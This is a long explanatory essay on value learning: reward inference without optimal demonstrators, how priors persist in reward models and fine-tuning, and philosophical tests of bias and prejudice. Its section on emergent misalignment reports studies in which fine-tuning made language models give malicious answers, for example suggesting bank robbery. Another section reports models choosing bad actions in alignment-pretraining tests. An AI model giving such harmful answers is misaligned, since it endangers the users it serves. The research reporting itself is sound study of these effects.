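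*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) has somebody declare a limit on how much each demonstrator loses by choosing badly, instead of assuming a formula for errors. The learner keeps every reward function under which no demonstrator loses more than their limit. Suppose the rewards for cake and fruit add up to 1, and the true rewards are 0.2 for cake and 0.8 for fruit. Ana takes cake on 80% of days and loses 0.6 each time, so she loses 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 a day on average. With a limit of 0.5, the learner keeps the true reward function, but also every reward function under which cake is better.

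Suppose the learner also sees the orders Ana places a week ahead, when she picks fruit 90% of the time, and is told that these choices lose at most 0.1. If cake were better by some gap, she would lose 0.9 times that gap, so cake can be better by at most 0.11. Most of the remaining possibilities favour fruit. This result depends on the declared limits, and a limit of 0.1 on her canteen choices would have made the learner exclude the truth.

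Kim and colleagues prove that new demonstrations can only shrink the set of possible reward functions, provided that nobody loosens the earlier limits. If all the limits are correct and the demonstrations together rule out enough wrong answers, the truly best policy is at least nearly optimal under every remaining reward function, even if no demonstrator was close to it. They also construct cases in which learners based on the Boltzmann and Bradley-Terry formulas keep making a sizeable error, however small the guaranteed error of Kim and colleagues' method becomes. This happens partly because these learners tend to assign high rewards to whatever people do often. A reward function that assigns the same value to everything satisfies every limit, so Kim and colleagues' method needs another rule to exclude it.

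### What each assumption makes identifiable

A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the given kind would determine it. In the table, we assume the learner has a correct model of the environment and, where it matters, the correct discount factor.

| Assumption | What it makes identifiable | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula | Differences in reward between answers | Raters share an error or want different things |
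| Choices follow the Boltzmann formula in one environment | Differences in value between plans in that environment | Systematic mistakes look like wants |
| The same, with a known average reward in each situation | The whole reward function | A wrong anchor fits equally well but misleads when the environment changes |
| Choices follow the Boltzmann formula in two sufficiently different environments | The reward function, up to a constant | A mistake that is equally strong in both looks like a want |
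| The person chooses perfectly in tasks that the learner designs | The reward function, up to a constant | The learner measures wants and impulses together |
| The person's average loss shrinks towards zero | The best option in each situation | Some bad habits never fade |
| Each demonstrator's loss stays below a declared limit | A set of possible reward functions | A low limit excludes the truth and a high one excludes very little |
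| The person plans alike in similar tasks, and some rewards are known | The planner and the other rewards, in favourable cases (Shah and colleagues tested this but did not prove it) | The person plans differently in the new task, or the "known" rewards are wrong |

Declared limits and known rewards can lead a learner to infer Ana's preferences correctly because they let a person specify which of her choices to trust. That person has to decide whether she chooses more wisely at the canteen counter or a week ahead.

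## Does more data remove a bad starting assumption?

The person who tells a learner which of Ana's choices to trust may be wrong, and so may anyone who supplies another assumption. Whether more data will correct the learner depends mainly on whether the rival assumptions predict different data.

Suppose a learner starts at 10 to 1 against the truth, and each observation is twice as probable under the truth as under the rival hypothesis. Three observations multiply the odds by 8, which is not quite enough. A fourth makes it 16, and the truth now leads by 1.6 to 1. A much worse start costs surprisingly little, since a learner that begins at a million to one against the truth needs only 20 such observations. In general the number needed is just over

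$$\frac{\ln(\text{prior odds against the truth})}{\ln(\text{likelihood ratio})}$$

Real observations don't all support the same conclusion, as Ana's mix of cakes and fruits shows, so a learner usually needs more of them than this.

The strength of each observation matters more than the starting odds. With a likelihood ratio of 1.01, a learner needs 232 observations to overcome starting odds of 10 to 1 against the correct hypothesis. With a ratio of exactly 1, the odds stay at 10 to 1 however much data the learner sees. This happens when the learner has to choose between "Ana likes cake" and "Ana likes fruit but always takes the sweetest thing in sight", because both hypotheses predict the same choices.

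### Blackwell and Dubins on merging opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic theorem about learners with different priors in 1962. Let P and Q be the probabilities that two learners give to every possible sequence of observations. P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the result: if this condition holds and both learners see the same record, then

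$$\sup_{D}\,\bigl|P(D \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) - Q(D \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\bigr| \to 0$$

with probability 1 according to P. Here D ranges over all future events, including ones about the very long run, so the learners' largest disagreement about anything they have yet to observe shrinks to nothing. If P happens to be the true process, the second learner ends up predicting as well as someone who knew the truth from the start. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that a Bayesian learner meets the condition if it mixes several hypotheses and gives the true one some positive weight.

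Absolute continuity is a stricter condition than it may look. A learner with an exclusive bias, such as one that gives Lent a probability of zero, violates it. Two learners can also violate it when both give every finite record a positive probability. Suppose one is certain that Ana takes cake on 80% of days, independently from day to day, and the other is certain that the figure is 79%. The first gives probability 1 to her long-run share being exactly 80%, and the second gives it probability 0, so their opinions never merge. Two learners who lean towards different figures but rule out none do satisfy the condition. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary, so a better proof could not remove it.

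The guarantee is also relative to P. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that, on the Bayesian reading, the theorem shows only that the first learner believes the other learner's forecasts will approach its own. If the world follows a process that the first learner has ruled out, the theorem does not guarantee that the forecasts will converge.

The theorem has a more serious limit for a value learner, because it is about predictions of observations. What Ana wants is not an observation, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that two learners will ever agree about which dessert would be better for her.

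### Three learners and unlimited lunches

Statisticians describe such cases by splitting the unknowns in two. Let φ be whatever fixes the probability of the data, and λ a quantity that makes no further difference to it. Then the likelihood is the same for every value of λ, and Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\lambda \mid \varphi, D) = p(\lambda \mid \varphi)$$

Once the learner knows φ, the data D do not change its prior beliefs about λ. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) explains that the data can still have an indirect effect, because finding out φ may rule out some values of λ.

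Ana's lunches show that cake's advantage over fruit and the pull of her impulse add up to 1.39 points. Suppose three learners start with the same bell-shaped prior for the advantage, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. They have different bell-shaped priors for the impulse, and each treats the two quantities as independent before seeing any data.

| Prior for the pull of the impulse | Estimate of cake's advantage after unlimited lunches | Remaining standard deviation |
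|---|---|---|
| Centre 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 1.37 | 0.10 |
| Centre 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Centre 2, standard deviation 1 | −0.31 | 0.71 |

All three learners predict that she will choose cake on 80% of days. The first two would bring her cake and the third would bring fruit, and observing more lunches will not change any of these choices. The first learner is by far the most confident, but only because it assumed at the start that she is barely impulsive.

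Some priors link the unknowns so closely that the data determine one that they could not determine without the link. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) gives conditions under which this happens. The answer then depends on the assumed link.

A more cautious learner can report a range. If it assumes only that the impulse adds between 0 and 2 points, cake's advantage must lie between −0.61 and 1.39. According to *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012), with enough data a Bayesian's probabilities concentrate around the range that the data allow. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) therefore puts a prior only on how often people make each choice, which data can determine, and calculates the range from that. An empty range can also expose a bad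 assumption. If the learner had assumed that the advantage and the impulse were each below half a point, no pair of values would add up to 1.39. But if the range includes both positive and negative values, a helper still can't tell which dessert to bring.

A harmful bias lasts longest on questions where the learner has to assume something. If a learner wrongly expects Ana to choose fruit, observing her lunches will soon correct that expectation. But observing more lunches will never correct the assumption that her habits always show what she wants, because her choices alone don't show whether she wanted what she ate.

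### Ten reward models and 54 prompts

A reward model has a starting point, the language model its developers build it from, although it is not an exact Bayesian learner. Christian and colleagues, who traced the leanings towards "Love" and "Freedom" to that starting point, also measured how large such differences are and how much training removes them.

One study examined ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. It used 54 prompts that asked for a one-word answer, half about the best thing in the world and half about the worst, and compared how the models ranked two sets of words that psychologists had compiled. Agency words concern a person's own goals and achievements, such as "success" and "freedom", while communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends". On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based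 models did, and communion words lower. On the negative prompts, both differences reversed.

The differences were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations, which Christian and colleagues call medium. For two bell-shaped distributions this far apart, a random draw from the higher one is larger than a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time. The effect was easier to see among the highest-scoring words. On average, the top ten for a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while the top ten for a Llama-based model included between three and four communion words and two or three agency words.

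A difference in size weakens this comparison, since three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. The underlying language models provide clearer evidence. The same split appeared in small Gemma and Llama models trained to follow instructions, and in the earlier versions trained only to predict text. Christian and colleagues also compared 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models of various sizes. In every pair, "Freedom" scored above "Love" on a measure of what distinguishes Llama from Gemma, and the gap generally grew with size.

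They also trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical settings and data. In a run on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed, and levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. Across runs on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, the gap was smaller with more data, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

That figure does not apply to every model. Reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, leaned towards communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones, and after 100,000 comparisons they still differed from both the Gemma-based and Llama-based models. A Llama-based and a Gemma-based model that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also differed strikingly from each other. This pair is weaker evidence about the effect of more data, because the training method was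 designed to preserve the underlying model's ability to generate text and may have preserved its leanings too.

These results measure the distance between the models, so they don't show that either leaning is a prejudice. Nobody has a neutral ranking of love and freedom to compare each model against, and a model that ranked the two equally would also have a leaning. Closing the gap wouldn't prove the models right either. If all the raters undervalued friendship, enough of their comparisons would lead both models to undervalue it too.

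### Comparisons that say little about values

One likely reason for such persistence is that most comparisons have a likelihood ratio close to 1 on questions of value. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested this by following Llama and Qwen language models through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, and then through training on preferences between answers. At intervals they asked the models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and recorded how far the answers supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral.

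The first stage of training, on sample answers, set the models' positions, often very early. Answers from real chatbot conversations made a Llama model much more neutral about immigration, while a synthetic set made it more supportive, although both sets are usually used to teach models to follow instructions. Preference training on two popular data sets then changed the models' positions little. The preferred and rejected answers in those sets expressed nearly the same values and differed mostly in length, tone or style.

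Bhatia and colleagues next built a set of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. Training on these pairs could change a model's values, but the result depended on the algorithm. DPO, a common method, strongly amplified positions the model already favoured, but moved it only part of the way towards positions it did not favour. PPO, another common method, hardly changed the model's values because it penalises departures from the starting model. Weakening that penalty allowed larger changes, so developers partly control how much a starting point persists.

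Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar pattern with a test of politeness. In the test, a speaker has tasted a friend's cake, privately rates it from one to five stars, and must choose what to say. They used a model's choices to estimate how much weight it put on being informative, on being kind and on how the speaker would come across. They trained one Qwen and one Llama model with two sets of feedback and two algorithms, making eight combinations. These weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Feedback that emphasised harmlessness led to more weight on kindness than feedback that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions. But the Qwen models continued to put more weight on being informative than the Llama models did, whichever feedback they received.

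PPO was an exception, bringing all four of its models to about the same balance between seeming informative and seeming kind. Each model also went through the preference data only once, so longer training might have brought the other models closer together.

### A charter or the cheapest crew

If irrelevant data explain why a bias lasts, a little relevant data should remove it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that closely resembles a calculation with prior odds. Language models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. One model first learned from documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another from documents about dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew. Each set of documents contained 190 million tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. Both models then trained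 on the same 8,192 examples, in which the crew favoured under the charter was always the cheapest.

These examples fit both motives equally well, so the earlier documents determined what the models learned from them. On new voyages where the motives conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the earlier documents. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second took the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. But in conversation, the first model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

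The training method also mattered. Models trained on the ambiguous task by reinforcement learning instead of imitation, with no written reasoning before the answer, mostly came to choose the cheapest crew even if they had studied the charter. The examples favoured neither motive, so some of the bias must have come from the method. Most of these results come from a single training run per setting, in a simple fictional world.

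A starting point can persist through much more training when the later data don't bear on it directly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on data that differed only in what it said about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. Another was also trained on synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well in difficult situations. On questions that offered an AI assistant a good and a bad course of action, the first model chose the bad one 45% of the time and the second 9%. Both then went through identical further training, including general safety examples. When tested afterward with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, they chose the bad action 34% and 9% of the time.

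However, a third model's early training included extra documents about AI systems behaving badly, and after the same further training it did better than the model whose early training used only ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

### From insecure code to robbing a bank

A starting point also affects how far a model extends a lesson. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect now called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong advice about health, law and other subjects. When a model trained on bad advice about car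 maintenance was asked for ten quick ways to make money, it listed robbing a bank first.

Mitchell's argument applies here. The 6,000 examples fit both the rule "write insecure code when someone asks for code" and the rule "harm people whatever they ask for", so something in the model or the training method must determine which rule the model learns.

Wang and colleagues think that a model learns to imitate many characters, some of them malicious, while it learns to predict text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones. They looked for internal features that became more active after this training and found one that responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Amplifying that feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the retrained models. Reinforcement learning could also cause misalignment, although it gives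 a model only a score for each answer. A score could hardly teach a model malice in detail, which suggests that the model already had some representation of it.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues dispute the role of characters. Before training models on harmful examples, they measured how close each test question was to those examples in the model's internal representations. Closer questions got more harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. Instructing a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern. Form mattered as well as content. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, shrank the effect by about half on average.

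On either explanation, what the model learned before the harmful examples affects how it generalises from them. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that the model's internal response to a question before the harmful training predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in how harmful its answers were afterwards. But the same model generalised differently from different harmful data sets, so the starting point only partly explains the result.

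Those two results are correlations. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) adds an experiment that changed the starting point directly. A first round of fine-tuning made the lessons of a second round carry over more widely to other contexts. But a different starting point doesn't always have an effect. Wang and colleagues found that versions of GPT-4o with and without safety training were about equally susceptible to misalignment when trained to imitate bad answers. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, which used a different model, the version without safety training became more misaligned.

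Researchers also disagree about how stable the change is. Wang and colleagues almost completely reversed it with about 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) initially found a similarly rapid recovery, but attributes most of it to a difference in answer length. With the lengths evened out, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says that researchers still dispute why models generalise so broadly, and warns that some tests confuse misalignment with a general loss of ability.

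How far a trait spreads may still be predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that there is often a regular relationship between how often a model shows a trained trait on the subject it was trained on and how often it shows the trait on other subjects. The relationship depends on which parts of the network the training changes. For unsafe behaviour, changes to the earlier layers spread further than changes to the later ones, but for flattery the depth made little difference. A developer who uses a few hundred examples to correct a reward model's leaning therefore can't tell from the examples alone how far the correction will spread.

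## What makes a bias a prejudice?

Before developers correct a leaning in a reward model, somebody has to judge that the leaning is a fault. Calling it a bias doesn't settle the matter, because a learner with no biases couldn't generalise at all. Here are three assumptions that a value learner might start with:

- People generally avoid pain.
- Women's stated ambitions are insincere.
- Speakers of a low-status dialect are less competent.

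A learner could use any of these three assumptions to reach conclusions from less data. Most people would keep the one about pain and call the other two prejudices. Philosophers have proposed several tests that might justify this judgment, but the tests sometimes give different results.

### The bias paradox

In the 1980s feminist scholars showed that male dominance had distorted work in history, biology and other subjects. Many of them also rejected the ideal of impartiality, arguing that everyone sees the world from a particular position. The philosopher Louise Antony pointed out that these criticisms conflict, because if nobody can be impartial, it is hard to say what is wrong with men being partial. She called this the bias paradox in 1993 and gives her answer in *The Importance of Being Partial* (2022).

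Antony judges a bias by whether it leads towards truth in the environment where people use it, so the same bias can be helpful in one environment and harmful in another. For example, people tend to assume that the members of a category share a hidden nature. Children who hear that Rosie "is a carrot-eater" are more likely to expect the same of others than children who hear that she eats carrots whenever she can. This habit is useful with ticks, because it is sensible to be wary of them all even though only a tiny fraction carry Lyme disease. With an unfamiliar group of people, it leads us to mistake the behaviour of a few for the nature of everyone. Antony notes that the way people speak is a powerful cue for this kind of grouping, so speakers of a low-status dialect are an obvious target.

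To lead towards truth, a bias has to do more than predict correctly. Suppose the schools in a town neglect children who speak the local dialect, and these children later do worse in office jobs. A learner that expects dialect speakers to do worse will often be right. Antony accepts that polls support a similar claim, "women want to be mothers". But when somebody uses it to explain why Harvard has so few women scientists, it suggests that women are like this by nature, and draws attention away from the arrangements that make women, but not men, choose between a career and a family. The learner would make the same mistake if it inferred from dialect speakers' worse results that they are less able.

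Antony also wants inquirers to have no stake in the result, and since few people manage that, she wants researchers to have varied interests. By this standard, a company that earns money from the time people spend with its chatbot is badly placed to judge whether they want to spend that time. Scheman (2013), in a reply to Antony, adds that a good way of forming beliefs must be one that a wide range of other people can reasonably trust. If examiners have marked dialect speakers down for generations, those speakers have reason to distrust the next examiner, even an accurate one.

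### Departure from a genuine norm

Thomas Kelly's *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) starts from the everyday use of "bias" as a criticism, and defines a bias in this sense as a systematic departure from a genuine norm. A referee who favours one team departs from the norm of impartiality, and a man who believes whatever comforts him from the norm of following the evidence. Mitchell's inductive biases need not depart from any norm, so this definition removes the paradox. Kelly also recognises a neutral sense, in which a bent coin is biased because it departs from the standard set by fair coins. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against adding that sense.

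In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) define bias neutrally, as deviation from a standard, and ask anyone who alleges bias to name the standard. They report that women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers in the United States and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures deviate from women's share of the population, but whether either is unjust depends on a moral standard and on how the figures came about. Sometimes a designer can meet one standard only by violating another. For example, developers of a program that helps allocate healthcare might train it on data showing the allocation they think is right instead of the actual one. The data would then be statistically biased for a moral reason.

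Stinson (2022) points out in *Conceptual Issues in Algorithmic Bias* that a statistical bias can also lead to a moral one. For instance, if a marking program was trained on few essays in a dialect, its errors may mostly affect students who write in that dialect.

Some systematic departures from a norm don't look like bias. A reviewer of Kelly's *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines a basketball referee who always blames the attacker for a certain kind of collision when the rules blame the defender. Because the referee does this to both teams equally, he seems incompetent, not biased. Kelly responds to such cases by saying he is refining the concept for theoretical use, not capturing every ordinary use of the word.

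Kelly thinks that many biases depart from the more specific norm of treating like cases alike. The assumption about women's ambitions clearly departs from it if the learner believes what men say about theirs. However, the reviewer recalls a football player who said that his coach treated everyone the same, like dogs. A learner that disbelieved everybody's stated ambitions would treat women and men alike, but it would serve them all badly.

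#### Three evaluators and a program

Johnson defends an account closer to Mitchell's, in which a bias is whatever leads a system to one conclusion when its evidence fits several. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) gives the example of Mary, who applies to study mathematics. Mr T, who has written books arguing that women are worse at abstract thought, rejects her. Ms O sincerely believes in equality, but Mary just seems less suitable to her. MatGPT, a program trained on the records of past students with successful careers, most of whom were men, also rejects Mary. All three go from "Mary is a woman" to "Mary is unsuitable", so Johnson says they share a bias, although only Mr T could report it.

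The differences between Mr T and MatGPT affect how their biases can be corrected. An argument might change Mr T's mind, but it won't change MatGPT, which has no belief about women to revise. Johnson suggests that biases in human perception may likewise respond better to training with counterexamples than to reasoning.

Hiding Mary's gender may not help either. Another evaluator, Dr R, sees only test scores. If women score lower because they had less help preparing, the scores act as a proxy for gender, and Johnson argues that we could still call Dr R's method biased against women. A learner that relies on postcodes could disadvantage dialect speakers in the same way, even if it has no record of how they speak.

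Johnson's definition is neutral, so it needs a further theory to separate harmful biases from useful ones. She suggests that Kelly's norms could supply it. Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* (2025) answers that many typical cases of bias don't involve evidence that fits several conclusions. A father who insists that his daughter won a race, after seeing a photograph of her finishing second, is biased even though the evidence fits only one conclusion.

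The assumption about pain may also break a norm, if people hold it without evidence. Kelly considers someone born believing that pit bulls are dangerous. Kelly argues that if they are dangerous and evolution favoured people who believed it, this person knows it, because the belief isn't true by accident. The reviewer disagrees, giving the example of a man who can always point north because of an inborn compass but has no evidence that he has one. The reviewer thinks he doesn't know that he is pointing north. If babies are born expecting others to avoid pain, Kelly could count this as knowledge from the start, but the reviewer would want them to have evidence first.

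### Resistance to evidence

The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954) that a mistaken prejudgement becomes a prejudice only if new knowledge cannot reverse it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker adds that the person must be at fault for holding it. Vinten (2025), in *On Prejudice*, defends this standard view and illustrates it with a much-discussed case. Solomon grows up in an isolated farming village and believes that women are not half as competent as men at abstract thinking. Everyone he trusts says so, and he has never met a woman who does abstract work. Fricker regards this as an honest mistake, but says he is prejudiced once he goes to university, studies alongside women who are good at abstract thinking, and keeps his belief.

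Endre Begby, in *The Epistemology of Prejudice*, replies that Solomon may still be reasoning well. Solomon believed only that women are worse on average, not that every woman is worse than every man. He also expects a university to select the cleverest people, so he should expect to meet clever women there. Their presence is about as probable if he is right as if the sexes are equal, so the likelihood ratio is near 1.

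Solomon would learn more if he counted the women. Suppose he thinks that women score one standard deviation lower than men on average, with the same spread, and that the university admits anyone who scores more than two standard deviations above the men's average. About 2.3% of men would qualify but only 0.13% of women, so if equal numbers apply, he should expect about one student in 18 to be a woman. A class of ten women and 20 men would be nearly 10,000 times as likely if men and women had equal ability as it would be if he were right. He could then decide that the gap is smaller than he thought. Begby points out that he would have responded correctly to the evidence and would still be prejudiced.

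Napolitano (2023), in *Prejudice, generics, and resistance to evidence*, distinguishes two things a stereotype can mean. It can describe what most members of a group are like, as in "American barns are red", or what the group is like by nature, as in "Sharks attack bathers", which is true although most sharks never do. A man who thinks women are homemakers by nature can therefore meet any number of women with careers without having to change his mind. But evidence that upbringing and pay explain who stays at home should change it, and he is at fault if he ignores that evidence. Napolitano doubts that a belief about numbers alone is a prejudice. People who want better schools for dialect speakers, for example, need to know that these children get worse results.

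Allport's test is harder to apply to assumptions about what people want. Suppose a woman says she hopes to become a judge, and studies law for years. Someone who thinks she is insincere can say she is trying to please her father. Each new piece of behaviour fits both accounts, as with Ana's cake. People's behaviour also fits both the assumption that they don't want pain and the alternative that they want it and reliably fail to get it. If resistance to evidence were enough to make an assumption a prejudice, all the normative assumptions that a value learner needs would be prejudices.

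Fricker's requirement of fault avoids this result, but we then need a way to tell when refusing to reconsider is a fault. Inconsistency is a good sign that it is. If the doubter takes years of study as proof of ambition in a man but not in a woman, he is making an exception to his own rule for inferring wants from behaviour. The assumption about pain involves no such exception.

### Wrong done to the people judged

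Begby separates whether a belief is reasonable from whether anyone is wronged because of it. In Cardiff University's *Prejudiced Belief* (2021), he compares prejudiced beliefs with the belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. Both may be false, but prejudiced beliefs can also demean people and lead to discrimination. If an employer turns away a dialect speaker, whether the speaker was wronged depends on the speaker's rights, not on what the employer had good reason to believe, so a blameless employer may still owe compensation. Begby adds that if prejudice always involved irrationality, victims would have to prove something about the employer's mind to get redress.

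This approach suits machines well. Researchers have measured dialect bias in reward models, and we can see that a reward model's scores are unfair without deciding whether the model is blameworthy.

But harm alone is too broad a test. A driving examiner who fails a dangerous driver harms the driver but does not wrong him. To tell harming from wronging, we need a view about what people are entitled to.

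A sound assumption can also lead someone to wrong a particular person. Suppose a midwife assumes that everyone wants to avoid pain, and ignores a woman who has refused pain relief. Although the assumption is true of most people, the woman can justly complain that the midwife let it overrule her refusal. A value learner therefore has reason to treat even its best assumptions as preferential biases.

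### Gadamer's test and Habermas's objection

Gadamer held that nobody can understand anything without prejudgements, so he needed a way to tell the true ones from the false. In *Truth and Method* he wrote that only temporal distance could do this. For example, people find art easier to judge once the interests of its own day have faded. In the 1986 edition he changed "only" to "often", and explained in a note that other kinds of distance can help too. This correction was sensible, since the belief that women are inferior lasted for thousands of years. A value learner also can't wait for centuries, but it can learn now from people who differ from those it already knows.

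The other part of the test is openness. Warnke (1997) explains in *Legitimate Prejudices* that readers who expect a text to make sense and to teach them something can notice the prejudgements that get in the way. The legitimate prejudgements are those that survive when the reader puts them at risk. Gadamer's example is the classical ideal of excellence, which still guides people's judgements about education after they have criticised its narrowness.

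A prejudiced interpretation can still make sense of everything. Warnke describes a man who believes that women refuse sex even when they want it. He can fit a woman's refusal, and even her struggles, into a consistent story in which she is only following a custom. Someone who thinks women's ambitions are insincere can explain away a woman's law degree in the same way. Openness is supposed to prevent this, because a man who accepts that a woman may mean what she says can recognize when she does. But he may sincerely believe he is open and still misinterpret everything she does.

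The social theorist Jürgen Habermas had raised the general problem in the 1960s. A tradition can hand down domination along with insight, and the people inside it may not see the domination because it has shaped how they talk. If every school calls one dialect "correct", its speakers' advantage will look like a fact about grammar, even to the children it disadvantages. Habermas concluded that critics must understand what people say and also examine the conditions behind it, such as power and labour.

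Gadamer replied that such critics cannot step outside tradition either, because their theory of how power distorts understanding is also an interpretation that relies on prejudgements. He is right, but this shows only that the critics may be wrong. A researcher who gives graders the same answers in two dialects also relies on assumptions, but they needn't include the assumption that one dialect's speakers are less competent.

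Warnke considers a dispute in which both sides make Habermas's charge. Some feminists hold that pornography has distorted how men understand women, and others hold that the campaign against it rests on old stereotypes of female purity. Each side can explain away whatever the other says. Warnke suggests that each side instead treat the other as a possible source of correction, and thinks both have something to learn. This is good advice when both sides can get a hearing, but it helps less with the woman who wants to be a judge, because the prejudice against her consists in discounting what she says. Warnke accepts that racist and sexist beliefs about people's abilities are different, because they plainly fail when people check them against the facts.

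### The three assumptions compared

| Test | People generally avoid pain | Women's stated ambitions are insincere | Speakers of a low-status dialect are less competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it lead towards truth? (Antony) | Yes | No, if women mean what they say | No. Where bad schooling makes it predict well, it still gives the wrong reason |
| Does it depart from a genuine norm? (Kelly) | No, unless a norm forbids beliefs without evidence | Yes, if the learner believes men who say the same things | Yes, if speakers are equally able or the learner judges equal work differently |
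| Does its holder culpably resist evidence? (Allport, Fricker) | No, although behaviour can't prove that people don't want pain | Usually, because the holder explains away evidence accepted from men | Only if the holder has met good evidence against it |
| Does acting on it wrong people? (Begby) | Rarely, when it overrules someone's own word | Yes | Yes, even if the holder is blameless |
| Does it survive openness to others? (Gadamer) | Yes, with exceptions | No, if the listener is really open | No, but a shared idea of "correct" speech may protect it |

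The results of the tests differ least for women's ambitions and most for an employer who, like Solomon, grew up among people who all believe that dialect speakers are less able. On the standard view, this employer has made an honest mistake. Begby would call the belief a prejudice, because he defines prejudice as a negative stereotype about a group, however well the evidence supports it. In practice the disagreement matters less than it seems to. Whether to blame the employer depends on the evidence, but the harm to dialect speakers is reason enough not to let a value learner copy the employer's judgements.

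### What could check a belief about values?

Judging an assumption by whether it is true requires a way to find out the truth that doesn't rely on that assumption. Employers can often check competence this way. If the job is repairing engines, an employer can see whose engines run. Even this check can go wrong, for example if the employer replaces it with a written test in the standard dialect.

It is much less clear how to check the belief that pain is bad, or that a woman's ambitions matter as much as a man's. Philosophers disagree about whether there are truths about value. Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025) defends the realist view that there are, and that scepticism about them is mistaken. Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026) questions how much would depend on this, since someone could know all these truths and still ask whether to consult them in deciding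 what to do. Non-cognitivists avoid that gap by treating the question of what one ought to do as the question of what to do, but then a belief about value has no separate fact to match.

Even if Williamson is right, a learner needs a method for finding these truths. It could rely on people's considered judgements, but people who have always heard a dialect mocked may consider the matter carefully and still look down on its speakers. It could look for agreement after discussion, but Habermas objects that power can produce agreement too.

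Kelly's account has the same difficulty, since people disagree about which norms are genuine. Johnson thinks it explains why people notice bias mainly in others. They check their own conduct against norms they already accept, and find that it conforms. In *Bias Defended*, Kelly argues that an unbiased believer is generally in a stronger position than a biased one to resist doubts raised by disagreement. But two people who accuse each other of bias can't use this argument to determine which of them is unbiased.

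A learner can reduce the problem by testing the factual parts of an assumption separately. If women's ambitions were insincere, few of the women who said they wanted to enter a closed profession would join once it dropped its barriers. If many do join, someone may still argue that women's ambitions are sincere but should count for less than men's. That is an ethical claim, which data cannot test.

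## When may a learner treat a preference as a distortion?

People will often pay more for a box of chocolates if they have just seen a high, unrelated number. Most of us would call that an error, but nobody would call it an error to pay more because the chocolate tastes better. Both are facts about how people behave, and a learner could in principle infer that someone prefers to pay more after seeing large numbers. The learner needs a reason to treat the two cases differently before it can call the first a distortion, meaning a gap between the preference people show and the one the learner ought to attribute to them.

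### Prices from a social security number

An irrelevant number can change how much people are willing to pay for something, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes an experiment in which 55 business students were shown six products, including wine, a cordless keyboard and Belgian chocolates. The students read the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. Students whose digits were in the highest fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the lowest fifth offered $16. For the chocolates, the averages were $21 and $10.

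The students' rankings were much steadier than their prices. Over 95% valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues conclude that people often have no definite price in mind, settle on one under whatever influence is present, and then keep their later choices consistent with it. A learner that looks for inconsistency as a sign of error may miss this influence, because a student whose first price came from her social security number may choose consistently from then on.

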